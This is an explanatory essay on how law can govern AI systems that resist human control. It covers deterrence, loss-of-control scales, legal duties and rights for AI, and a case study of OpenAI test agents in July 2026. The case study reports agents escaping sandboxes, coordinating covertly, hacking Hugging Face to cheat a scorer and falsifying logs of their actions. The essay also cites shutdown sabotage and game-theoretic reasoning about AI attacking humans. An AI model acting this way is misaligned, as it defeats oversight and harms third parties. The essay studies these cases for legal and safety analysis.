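# Limits of regulation when AI systems resist human control

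## What regulation needs from those it governs

Regulation uses binding public rules, backed by monitoring and sanctions, to steer what people and organisations do. Food hygiene codes, bank capital rules and aircraft certification work this way. *We, the Robots?* (Chesterman, 2021) defines regulation more briefly as public control of a set of activities. It also describes the opposite case, in which activities that a public body would normally regulate fall outside its reach because AI systems now carry them out.

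The concern has become practical with AI agents, which are AI models connected to tools such as a web browser or a payment account, so that they can act over many steps with little human input. A person sets the agent's goal and the agent selects the means, a division that Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call goal autonomy and solution autonomy. The agent may select means that nobody expected, and occasionally means that somebody forbade. Resistance is behaviour by an AI system that defeats or evades instructions, monitoring or shutdown, whatever its cause. One agent may delete a log because its training rewarded finished tasks, and another because of something closer to a plan of its own, but an inspector finds the same missing log in both cases.

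One can ask three questions about any legal instrument meant for AI systems that resist human control: whom it binds, what it assumes about the AI system, and whether that assumption is true.

### How a rule takes effect

A law that forbids a chemical plant to discharge solvent into a river has an effect only if four conditions hold. The law must address someone who can obey it, in this case the plant's owner. An inspector must be able to detect a discharge, for instance by sampling the water downstream. The penalty must matter to the owner, who will otherwise treat it as a cost of business. Someone must also be able to correct the harm by closing the valve, cleaning the river and altering the plant to prevent another spill.

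Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft funded, point out that regulation of a company rests on the assumption that its staff know the risks of their activity and can control them. The owner of a plant, for example, knows where the pipes run. With AI, several companies each hold part of that knowledge. The developer, meaning the company that trains a model and normally holds its weights (the learned numbers that make the model up), knows many of its failure modes but not how customers will use it. The deployer, meaning the organisation or person who puts the model to use, knows the use but may not know the failure modes. Some risks arise only when the parts of a system are combined, so nobody knows of them until the system is running.

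The conduct of AI systems is also harder to observe. A language model asked to explain an action will give a plausible account, which may not match what led to the action. Reed and colleagues add that training by trial and reward may push agents towards strategies that evade monitoring, a claim they take from a paper on compliance with EU law. They also describe why companies will tend to prefer not to know what their agents do. Close monitoring produces evidence against the company, while a company that monitors little can plead ignorance.

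### Two possible addressees

A legislature can place a duty on the company or, at least in principle, on the AI system. Existing law places it on the company. Chesterman writes that legal systems deter identifiable persons, natural or juridical, meaning human beings and bodies such as companies that the law treats as persons. An AI system is neither kind of person. Calling it an "agent" does not change this, since Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense of parties who act with authority on someone else's behalf.

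An AI agent can break the law even if it has no legal status. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a founder who sets several agents to build a startup. One scrapes websites, perhaps against their terms of service, and another writes glowing forecasts for investors that may amount to misrepresentation. Kolt calls such agents de facto subjects of law because they either comply with the law or break it, whatever their classification. Whether sanctioning the agent itself would achieve anything is a separate question.

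If the law places a duty on the AI system, resisting human control may itself breach that duty, but if the duty is on the company, the system's resistance is only something the company should have prevented. A law that fines the company and leaves the system to its engineers still has to account for resistance, because resistance can weaken the deterrent effect of fines.

### Deterrence and the chance of being caught

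Deterrence prevents conduct by making its expected penalty larger than its expected gain. In the simplest version, which follows a line of analysis that the economist Gary Becker opened in 1968, a breach does not pay when

*p × F > G*

Here *p* is the chance that the authorities catch and penalize the offender, *F* is the size of the penalty, and *G* is the gain from the breach.

Suppose a firm saves $50 million by omitting a safeguard from its AI system, but faces $2 billion in liability if harm follows and investigators trace it to the omission. If the probability of this is 5%, the expected penalty is $100 million, twice the saving, so a firm that compares the two installs the safeguard. If the AI system conceals what happened by overwriting records or reporting work it has not done, and the probability falls to 1%, the expected penalty is only $20 million. The firm then has a financial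 reason to omit the safeguard, even though the firm, the statute and the liability have not changed. An AI system's resistance to human control can therefore weaken a law that places no duty on any AI system.

The tipping point is *G/F*, here 2.5%. A legislature could try to compensate by raising the fine, which would have to exceed $5 billion at *p* = 1%. But a firm cannot pay more than it owns. If this one is worth $3 billion, its expected penalty cannot exceed $30 million, however large the fine. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, and *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) lists this among the problems with liability after the event. The paper examines a proposal to build AI agents that obey the law, and reports the view of the proposal's supporters that such liability will often be inadequate when the stakes are high and detection is difficult.

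Regulators can also penalise firms for missing safeguards instead of for harm. An inspector can check for a safeguard at the firm's offices before anything goes wrong, and an agent that later tampers with the firm's records does not change what the inspector found. But somebody has to know in advance which safeguards work.

The model is crude because it leaves out lost customers and reputation, which add to *F*, and assumes that the firm roughly knows *p*. A firm that does not realise its system hides things will keep behaving as if *p* were 5%, so concealment weakens deterrence only once the firm expects it.

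### Loss of control by degrees

Human control is the actual ability of the people responsible for an AI system to correct, limit or stop it. Human oversight, in which people watch the system's work and can intervene, is one way to achieve it. Loss of control means that those responsible can no longer prevent, stop or contain what the system does.

Resistance is only one way that people can lose control of AI systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) adopts a distinction between active loss of control, where AI systems circumvent or oppose oversight, and passive loss, where people hand over decisions until these become too complex or opaque to supervise. It also distinguishes control from alignment, the degree to which a system's behaviour follows what its developers and users legitimately want. A perfectly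 aligned system stays controllable, but a misaligned one may also be under control if the safeguards around it hold.

For the degrees, the most worked-out scheme comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios of loss of control in them, and judged 12 concrete enough to price. They then sorted outcomes by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

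- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a threshold adapted from a US homeland-security assessment.
- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can still contain, though perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here.
- **Strict loss of control** is maximally severe and permanent. The other four scenarios, all of human extinction, fall here.

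Deviation already happens, and the examples Stix and colleagues give include a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They do not count such events as loss of control in the strict sense. Their scheme uses the same dollar estimate for severity and for persistence, so the two scales measure the same thing, a weakness they partly acknowledge. A process that does little damage but that nobody can stop therefore has no obvious place in the scheme.

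The definition of loss of control matters once a legal duty depends on it. The Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act defines it as humans losing "the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, defines it as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Read literally, only the first definition covers the wiped database. Stix and colleagues doubt that the Code's drafters meant their definition to be so broad, since the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant effect on the European market.

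Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make a more basic criticism in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*: writers on the subject seldom explain what they mean by control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that it is always relative to who holds it and at what level. On their account, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, as when fabricated evidence overwhelms a court. The narrower notion of control, as the power to correct or stop a particular system, is more useful for questions of legal duty, because a duty has to specify who owes it and what it covers. But even with the narrower notion, it still matters whose control is at stake. A developer may be able to stop a model that its regulator cannot, and a regulator may have the power on paper to stop a model when the developer does not.

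The likelihood of the graver degrees is unsettled. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated the evidence "weakly plausible", which is a grade of the evidence and not a probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for extending its results from the laboratory to ordinary use, and the selection of studies probably favoured striking positive findings. But the review covers systems only up to mid-2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

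### The argument that control must come first

From these materials one can assemble an argument that regulation presupposes control and must therefore secure it in advance:

1. A rule changes conduct only if it addresses someone who knows the risks of an activity and can control them.
2. The people answerable for an AI system can comply with rules about its behaviour only as far as they can direct, watch and stop it.
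3. Resistance takes away some or all of that ability. It can also lower the chance that the authorities detect a breach, and with it the expected penalty.
4. The AI system cannot take the company's place as addressee, because imposing a sanction on it again requires that people control it.
5. Some harms from loss of control are irreversible, so a penalty afterwards comes too late to correct them.
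6. Therefore regulation of an AI system's conduct presupposes human control over the system, and where control might fail, the law must secure it beforehand.

The first premise is close to the position of Reed and colleagues, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds a similar assumption in the EU's AI Act, which assumes that risks can be identified, attributed to particular actors and mitigated. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the fourth by comparing switching off an AI system to a life sentence that a court could later reverse, provided that the power outlets stay under human control. The fifth appears in *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which observes that some governance works by learning from deployment, an approach that is of little use if lost control cannot be regained.

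The conclusion contains two claims, one about what regulation depends on and one about what lawmakers should do. Someone could accept the first but reject the second because they think serious loss of control is too unlikely to be worth preventing.

### The reply from the law of dangerous things

The main reply is that law has always governed dangerous things through the people responsible for them. A tiger has no legal duties, but the zoo that keeps it is liable if it mauls someone, and courts can enforce that liability without the tiger's cooperation. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) similarly argues that AI agents are fundamentally software, despite talk of digital workers, and cites the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions.

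The cases that Reed and colleagues collect show that regulators have mostly acted on this view. When Clearview AI's software gathered more than three billion facial images from the internet, data protection authorities in France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Greece held the company responsible. The Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from minorities as suspected fraudsters. It argued that no human had decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected that defence. These precedents are good evidence that a system's autonomy is a poor excuse, but weaker evidence about systems that resist control, because neither case turned on software evading the people who ran it.

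Existing law also limits responsibility. Liability for a human agent or a faulty machine generally depends on what the responsible person could foresee and what precautions they took. Reed and colleagues note that even duties that look absolute are less strict in practice, because regulators are more lenient with firms that followed official guidance and find it hard to justify severe penalties for isolated failures. This lowers *F* in the formula. Chesterman, writing mainly about narrower systems than today's agents, concluded that existing norms could deal with many but not all of the challenges of AI, and singled out uncontrollable or uncontainable AI as a possible threat more serious than autonomous weapons.

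The law of dangerous things relies on licences, inspections and enclosure standards as well as penalties. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for certifying self-driving vehicles and for what Reed and colleagues call, in effect, a driving test. A defender of the reply can therefore accept much of the argument's conclusion and deny only that it is new. The remaining dispute is about the third premise and how far resistance reduces the power of the people who hold the duty. An inspector can see whether a tiger is in its enclosure, but whether anyone can check that an AI agent is contained depends on the system and where it runs.

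## Proposals to place legal duties on AI systems

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law will do a poor job of deterring harm by AI agents if it can hold only developers and deployers liable. Even a careful deployer cannot foresee every decision an agent makes, and checking each one would cost more than the agent saves. The paper draws an analogy to a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. The law can punish the employee and, in some cases, Wal-Mart as well. A legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would deter such killings poorly, because the company seldom knows which of its employees is planning one, whereas the employee does know and can prevent it simply by not doing it.

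That is a reason to want a law that binds the AI system itself, but it does not show that such a law could work. According to the argument that control must come first, the law could not work, because people can punish a system only if they already control it.

### What a penalty can take away

A penalty works by taking away something the offender values. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey wrote in *Remedies for Robots* (2019), quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, that robots "will maximize whatever they are programmed to maximize", which need not include money. An agent that does not value money, freedom or its reputation has no reason to avoid fines, prison or scandal.

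A developer could perhaps build an agent that values its own money or freedom, but *Governing AI Agents* warns that this might backfire. An agent that cared about its own bank balance would have a conflict of interest whenever it handled a client's money, which is the problem that the law on human agents tries to control. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown. Many harms also come from incompetence, and a penalty would not stop a customer-service agent from misstating the refund policy because it had never met the question before.

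But the objection applies only to things an agent would have to value for their own sake. An agent can also lose something it needs to pursue its other goals.

### Penalties aimed at the agent's goals

In *'Hard AI Crime'*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) discuss an AI trading agent whose owner tells it to maximise profit and which learns, without anyone intending or foreseeing it, that market manipulation is profitable. It might engage in spoofing, placing large orders that it means to cancel before anyone can fill them. After the "flash crash" of 2010, investigators traced such orders to Navinder Sarao, who had chosen the strategy himself. In the AI case, the owner lacks the guilty mind that the crime requires, and the agent, in Nerantzi and Sartor's view, lacks the moral capacities that would make blame meaningful. They call this a hard AI crime. Convicting the owner would compromise the principle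 that criminal law punishes only the culpable, and a civil penalty may be smaller than the profit.

Nerantzi and Sartor propose a separate punitive regime for machines that gives up blame but keeps deterrence. Critics of Becker's model of deterrence object that real offenders are badly informed and seldom calculate, and that people have moral rights which forbid the state to use them merely as a means of deterrence. Neither objection applies to an agent that selects its actions by their expected utility and has no moral rights. Nerantzi and Sartor call such an agent *machina economica*, after *homo economicus*. They would penalise only harm that the agent intended, at least as a means to its goal, so that the penalty does not deter it from useful work that occasionally goes wrong. The penalty must be "gain-annulling", a notion they take from the American judge Richard Posner, which means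 that it leaves the offender with no prospect of profit. This may require more than compensating the victim.

Suppose that spoofing would earn $2 million and that the exchange catches one attempt in ten. To deter it, the penalty must exceed $20 million. A small firm might be unable to pay that much, but insolvency doesn't limit a penalty in the agent's own utility function (the formula by which it ranks outcomes), because the designer can make that penalty as large as necessary. But the agent still loses points only when someone detects the spoofing, so it has a reason to avoid detection.

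Somebody has to write the $20 million figure into the agent. The Max Planck Institute's *ai crime* project, which works on a deterrence formula of this kind, suggests that people can deter AI agents by intervening beforehand in how the agents make decisions, and that only humans are candidates for punishment, either for failing to build in such a mechanism or for delegating carelessly. On that account, the penalty on the machine is a design feature and the legal duty rests on people. The developer must also be able to install a preference and make it last, which is a large part of what alignment means. This may be possible in a trading program with an explicit profit formula, but an agent built on a language model has no line of code in which to write the figure. Arbel and colleagues describe such an agent's goals as generalisations from training data, rewards, the provider's instructions,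 the user's request and the agent's surroundings, so no human knows exactly what they are.

Arbel and colleagues therefore direct the penalty at resources outside the agent. Whatever its goal, an agent needs money, permissions and above all compute, the processing power on which it runs. An agent that manages a warehouse, for example, would do worse without money even if it did not care about money itself. Confiscation would thus frustrate almost any goal, and Arbel and colleagues expect a competent agent to avoid conduct that leads to it. They use "goal" in a purely behavioural sense, to mean the outcomes that a system tends to bring about as circumstances change. They note that even bacteria change course when the nutrients and toxins around them change.

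To persuade doubters, the theory's proponents built an online simulation in which language models respond to shifting legal incentives. Such a simulation can show that a model takes account of a penalty described to it, but not that it would do so over months of real work with opportunities to hide. The proponents also argue that an AI system's need for resources gives the law leverage. They accept that this need is a standard reason to fear advanced AI, since it gives a system with almost any goal a reason to acquire more resources and avoid shutdown.

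### Which AI did it

Confiscation has to target the agent that did the harm, which may be hard to identify. Arbel and colleagues imagine a case in 2030 in which a householder lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents to probe nearby access points. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the agent that authorised one of the routes.

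To hold a person responsible for an AI agent's action, a court has to connect the action to someone, much as banks must know which customer is behind a payment. The paper calls this thin identity. To penalise the agent itself, a court needs what the paper calls thick identity, a way of dividing AI programs into units that each pursue a stable and coherent set of goals.

They explain the need for it with identical twins, Anna and Betty, who live in a place where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But suppose each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants. Then Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and may transfer her property to Betty before a court can seize it. A court should punish selfish twins separately and devoted twins together, so it has to know what they care about.

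Anyone who can copy a model can make hundreds of copies, and a penalty against one copy may not deter it if the others share its goal. For example, a hundred copies might share a goal and hold $100,000 each, and one might commit a breach that advances the goal as much as $200,000 would. Even if the court is certain to catch the offender, confiscate its money and delete it, the group still gains the equivalent of $100,000, and the other ninety-nine copies carry on. The result changes if each copy wants to achieve the goal itself, because confiscation and deletion then end the offender's project. Copies of both kinds may run on the same weights and look alike to an inspector.

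There is a little experimental evidence on how models treat copies of themselves. Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted did so more when researchers added to the prompt that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models' self-interest extends to their copies. The result fits that inference, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that the dramatic wording led the models to produce a dramatic continuation.

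These uncertainties already affect policy. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models that avoid shutdown pose safety risks. Preserving the weights helps only if the goals belong to the weights rather than to a single conversation or a swarm. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess and mitigate the risk that a model evades their control, but Arbel and colleagues point out that it does not specify how to attribute an evasion when the model runs as millions of instances.

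### Corporations run by AI systems

One proposal is to create a new kind of legal person, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", instead of trying to count AI agents directly. Its proponents expect agents to sort themselves into these corporations.

A human owner would set up an A-corp, a legal entity that can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and give a cryptographic key to an AI manager. The law would make the A-corp's ownership transparent and treat anything an agent does with the key as the A-corp's act. The manager could issue limited tokens to other agents, such as one for inspecting network settings or one for purchases of up to $100. Anyone dealing with these agents could check their tokens against a public registry. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the tokens back to the A-corp and its owner, and a court could take the A-corp's assets.

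The sorting comes from the manager's self-interest. An A-corp cannot plead that a rogue subagent exceeded its authority, because the law recognises no entity below the A-corp. If a manager gives the full key to an agent with different goals, the assets may be squandered or confiscated, so the manager has a reason to share the key only with agents that share its goals. Some managers will misjudge this, and their A-corps will run out of money and compute and disappear. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to have coherent goals, so that a court can usefully penalise them.

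The paper acknowledges that the scheme needs compulsion. Some agents would lie about their identity, some customers would choose not to ask about it, and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car would have had no chance to check. The scheme would eventually require AI agents that act in public to do so through A-corps, and require businesses to verify them, with penalties for agents and businesses that don't comply.

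Confiscation can reach a system that already resists human control only if the system keeps its resources where a court can take them. Freezing an A-corp's account does nothing to a system that runs on stolen computing power. Arbel and colleagues reply that a model's weights can do nothing without compute, and that sellers of compute would prefer a registered buyer because the law protects their contracts with it. That may be true of ordinary sellers, but it leaves out theft and sellers who would rather not ask who is buying. Arbel and colleagues themselves expect some businesses to prefer not to know whom they deal with when they explain why voluntary registration would fail. The state would have to police the supply of compute closely enough to exclude unregistered systems, and a state that could do so would already have much of the control that the proposal was meant to provide.

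Another worry is the "treacherous turn", in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer has to. An A-corp might help such a system gather the resources it needs to reach that point. The paper argues that the system would seek resources anyway, in less visible ways, and that a lawful route to wealth makes going rogue less attractive. It does not claim that A-corps would solve the whole alignment problem.

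The authors concede in a footnote that the appeal of the lawful route would depend on the owner. Humans own the A-corp, and an owner who dislikes what the AI would do with the money can take it all out as dividends and close the company. The authors think the owner of a successful A-corp might rationally let its AIs spend some of the assets on their own goals, as a kind of salary. The AIs would still depend on the goodwill of an owner whose interests differ from theirs.

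The proposal could also weaken deterrence for owners. By default it would limit an owner's loss to the stake in the A-corp, partly to encourage people to adopt the form. A firm could then put a risky agent into a thinly funded A-corp and keep its other assets safe, and a new legal duty on the agent would not make up for the firm's reduced liability. Courts already hold owners personally liable in some such cases, and the proposal leaves room for stricter rules if experience shows they are needed.

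### Agents built to follow the law

An agent that obeys only to protect its resources resembles the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a man who keeps the law when it serves his interest. Nerantzi and Sartor model a potentially criminal AI agent on this figure, though they accept that designers could build machines with an overriding goal of complying with norms. In their 2025 article *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that developers should build such machines for high-stakes settings such as government. These agents should obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and refuse when a user orders them to break one. For example, if an official told such an agent to read citizens' private messages without a legally required warrant, it would refuse.

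The agent would have legal duties without being a legal person with a full set of rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework*, the 2025 critique of the proposal, finds this coherent because existing law already recognizes actors without full personhood. Programmers would not have to translate statutes into code, as earlier scholars had assumed they would, because current language models can read a statute and reason about it in ordinary language.

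The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described the difference between this agent and the bad man. Someone who takes an external point of view observes that drivers stop at red lights and that those who don't tend to get fined. Someone who takes the internal point of view treats the red light as a reason to stop and to criticise drivers who don't. Kolt uses "legal alignment" to mean building AI systems that act in keeping with legal rules, principles and methods, and that respect the values that sustain legal institutions. This requires agents that behave as if they held the internal point of view, whatever goes on inside them, and so obey even when nobody could catch them.

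It is doubtful that anyone can train an agent to adopt the law as its standard. *The Law-Following AI Framework* draws on experiments in which capable agents deceived people, attempted blackmail and took harmful actions that nobody had requested, often despite explicit prohibitions. It warns of "performative compliance", where an agent appears law-abiding under evaluation and defects once oversight weakens. Such an agent would refuse an unlawful order in a test, just as one that had adopted the law as its standard would. The paper proposes a benchmark to detect defection, training that makes lawful conduct part of the model's self-concept, and monitoring after release. Because monitoring is a form of human control, law-following under this proposal would supplement human control and could not replace it.

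The proposal offers no remedy for a system that already resists human control, because it concerns only how to build agents. The duty on the AI system has little force of its own here, though a court could enforce a duty on the developer to build the agent properly, or on a government department not to use one that fails the standard. O'Keefe and his co-authors can fairly answer that their purpose is prevention, and they present their account as a first step that leaves many questions open. But prevention by design works only if developers can align the agent, at least with the law.

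An agent that refuses an unlawful order is resisting human control, though in a welcome way. It must decide what the law requires, and it can be wrong or be tricked. Suppose a court has told a company to preserve its records, and the agent mistakenly concludes that shutting it down would destroy some of them. The agent would then treat its legal duty as a reason to keep running. A designer could allow the agent to decline tasks but never to obstruct a person who tries to stop it, which would put human control above the agent's own reading of the law. Kolt adds a longer-term complication: AI systems already help to draft and interpret legal texts, and may come to shape the rules that govern them.

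### A bargain with a misaligned system

In their 2024 article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein assume that some capable AI systems will be misaligned, and ask what would prevent conflict between those systems and people. They propose giving AI systems rights as well as duties.

They model the situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking means switching the AI system off or retraining it so that it loses its goals. For the AI system, it means permanently disempowering humans. The numbers below are illustrative, and only their order matters. In each cell, the first number is the payoff to humans and the second is the payoff to the AI system.

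| | AI leaves humans alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AI alone** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the AI system holds back, people do better by attacking (a payoff of 5 rather than 3), because this removes a dangerous rival. If it attacks, they again do better by attacking (1 rather than 0). The AI system faces the same payoffs. Both sides therefore attack and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise of peace does not solve it, since each side gains by breaking the promise. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one some animals have, would change little.

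They would instead give AI systems the basic private-law rights that corporations have, namely to make contracts, hold property and sue for wrongs. These rights support one another. A contract is of little use to a party that cannot keep what it earns, and property is of little use if others can take or wreck it without paying. With all of them in place, people and AI systems could make many small deals over a long period. Neither side would risk much on any one deal, and a party that cheated would lose the deals still to come. Salib and Goldstein compare the effect to the way in which trade tends to promote peace between nations. Suppose that trade adds 4 to each side's payoff for as long as both keep the peace:

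| | AI trades | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans trade** | 7, 7 | 0, 5 |
| **Humans attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Trading with a peaceful partner now yields 7, while attacking it yields 5. Attacking is still the better response to an attacker, so mutual attack remains possible and the outcome depends on trust. If *q* is the probability that the other side will trade, then trading yields 7*q* on average and attacking yields 5*q* + (1 − *q*). Trading is therefore the better choice once *q* exceeds one third, whereas in the original game it was never better, however high *q* was.

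The bargain does not require the system to be aligned, so it is the most promising of these proposals for a system that already resists human control. But the system would have to plan ahead, pursue its goals consistently and be able to buy things that further them. People would also have to keep their side of the bargain. A legislature could repeal the rights after an election, and a system that expected this would have less reason to accept.

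### When one side becomes far stronger

The tables give both sides equal payoffs, but that symmetry is unlikely to last. An AI system has a reason to keep the peace only while

*P + T > w × V − C*

where *P* is the value to it of being left alone, *T* its gain from trade, *w* its chance of winning a conflict, *V* the value of victory and *C* the cost of fighting. In the second table the left side is 3 + 4 = 7 and the right side is 5. As the system becomes more capable, *w* rises towards 1 and *C* falls towards zero. If victory is worth 9, because it brings control of the land, energy and computers that people now use, the right side approaches 9 and the system does better by attacking. *T* may fall too, since a more capable system can make for itself what it used to buy.

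A common answer is comparative advantage, the principle associated with the economist David Ricardo, whom Arbel and colleagues also cite. The principle shows only that trade is better than no trade. Even a party that is better at everything gains from trade, because time it spends on one task cannot be spent on another. An AI system that can design drugs, for example, should not use its compute to direct warehouse robots if people will move the boxes for less. The principle does not show that trading with people is better for the system than taking what they have, or that their wages would cover the land and energy they need to live.

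The imbalance may also favor people, particularly while AI systems are still weak. People who can switch a system off without risk gain from the bargain only if the system does more for them as a trading partner than as a tool. The company that holds the weights already receives the system's output, so it has little reason to start paying for it.

A system that grows stronger over time poses a further problem. It might trade peacefully until *w* is close to 1 and then attack. People who foresee this have a reason to attack while they still can, and a system that expects this has a reason to hide its capabilities. Contracts cannot solve the problem, because a system strong enough to win could also ignore the court. Salib and Goldstein themselves describe AI rights as a promising but limited safety measure.

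Even a lasting peace might leave people with little power, since AI systems that trade well would accumulate wealth. Arbel and colleagues answer the same objection to A-corps by comparing them with the alternative, in which the returns from automation may go to a few AI companies. With A-corps, they argue, the state can tax the wealth and redistribute it, and people keep the vote. This is a fair reply about inequality but a less convincing one about power, because it relies on elected governments staying in charge of an economy of which voters own and produce a shrinking share.

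The bargain is more likely to work if there are many AI systems and none could defeat all the others. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that live by trade to help stop one that turns rogue, which would lower *w* for any attacker. This works only if the A-corps have different goals. A thousand A-corps that run copies of one model may share its goals, like the devoted twins, and would then have no reason to stop one another. Arbel and colleagues mention that voters might choose to require developers to diversify how they train their models, so that AI systems do not all have the same goals. That duty would fall on developers, and a government would have to enforce it before any system became strong enough to do without the bargain.

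## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

None of these proposals was law in July 2026, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The agents had no legal duties and no assets that a court could take. The law could therefore act only through OpenAI, which had built the agents, ran them on its own computers and never meant them to attack anyone.

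Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two people from METR, which tests what AI models can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each agent had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and return a hidden string of text as proof. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and most were supposed to have no contact with the internet or one another. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public models have, to measure the full ability of the models it was testing.

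The isolation had been failing since May. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent was missing a file and left a note asking for it on an internal service that supplied the agents with software. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access at about that time.

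On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to the ExploitGym test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service out, and on 5 July staff investigating the outage found that someone or something had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement service. But the people leading the response did not understand what the message board meant, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

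The next day the agents were on the internet again. On 10 July one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left publicly exposed. Between 11 and 13 July agents used these credentials and weaknesses they discovered in Hugging Face's systems to take control of parts of its infrastructure and copy private source code and a limited amount of private data.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by autonomous AI agents and said that the company had informed law enforcement. Hugging Face did not know whose model was responsible. Its investigators had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models. Their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests, so the investigators switched to an open-weight model, one whose trained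 parameters anyone can download and run.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert inside OpenAI led to another investigation, and on 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. The two companies compared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. The California Attorney General's later *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives a different version, in which OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. In both versions, Hugging Face had already gone public before OpenAI knew that its own agents were the attackers.

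OpenAI's first containment measures came on 20 July, nine days after the agents had entered Hugging Face's systems and 23 days after the June alert. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of models, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI had not lost the part of human control that consists of being able to switch its models off, but for most of two months the people who could have decided to do so did not know that they needed to.

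### What the agents wanted

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the test. About 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, which has a public version, accounted for roughly 5%.

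Many of the agents had impossible tasks. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a shorter companion to the technical report, notes that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden strings without doing the hacking. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each string, so they looked for a way to fool it.

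METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions to copy. In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. The attempt was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

Some agents noticed that they were going beyond their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the plan was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially risky, then returned to the goal. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined, agents tampered with the record of their actions, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. These were small trials that a reader could easily spot, and Greenblatt writes that the agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. The agents still evaded their isolation and interfered with monitoring,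 which amounts to resistance to human control.

### Intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

A person who did what these agents did would have committed a federal crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization" and obtains information by doing so. It has separate offences for damage, one of which covers damage caused recklessly, but only if the intruder entered the computer on purpose.

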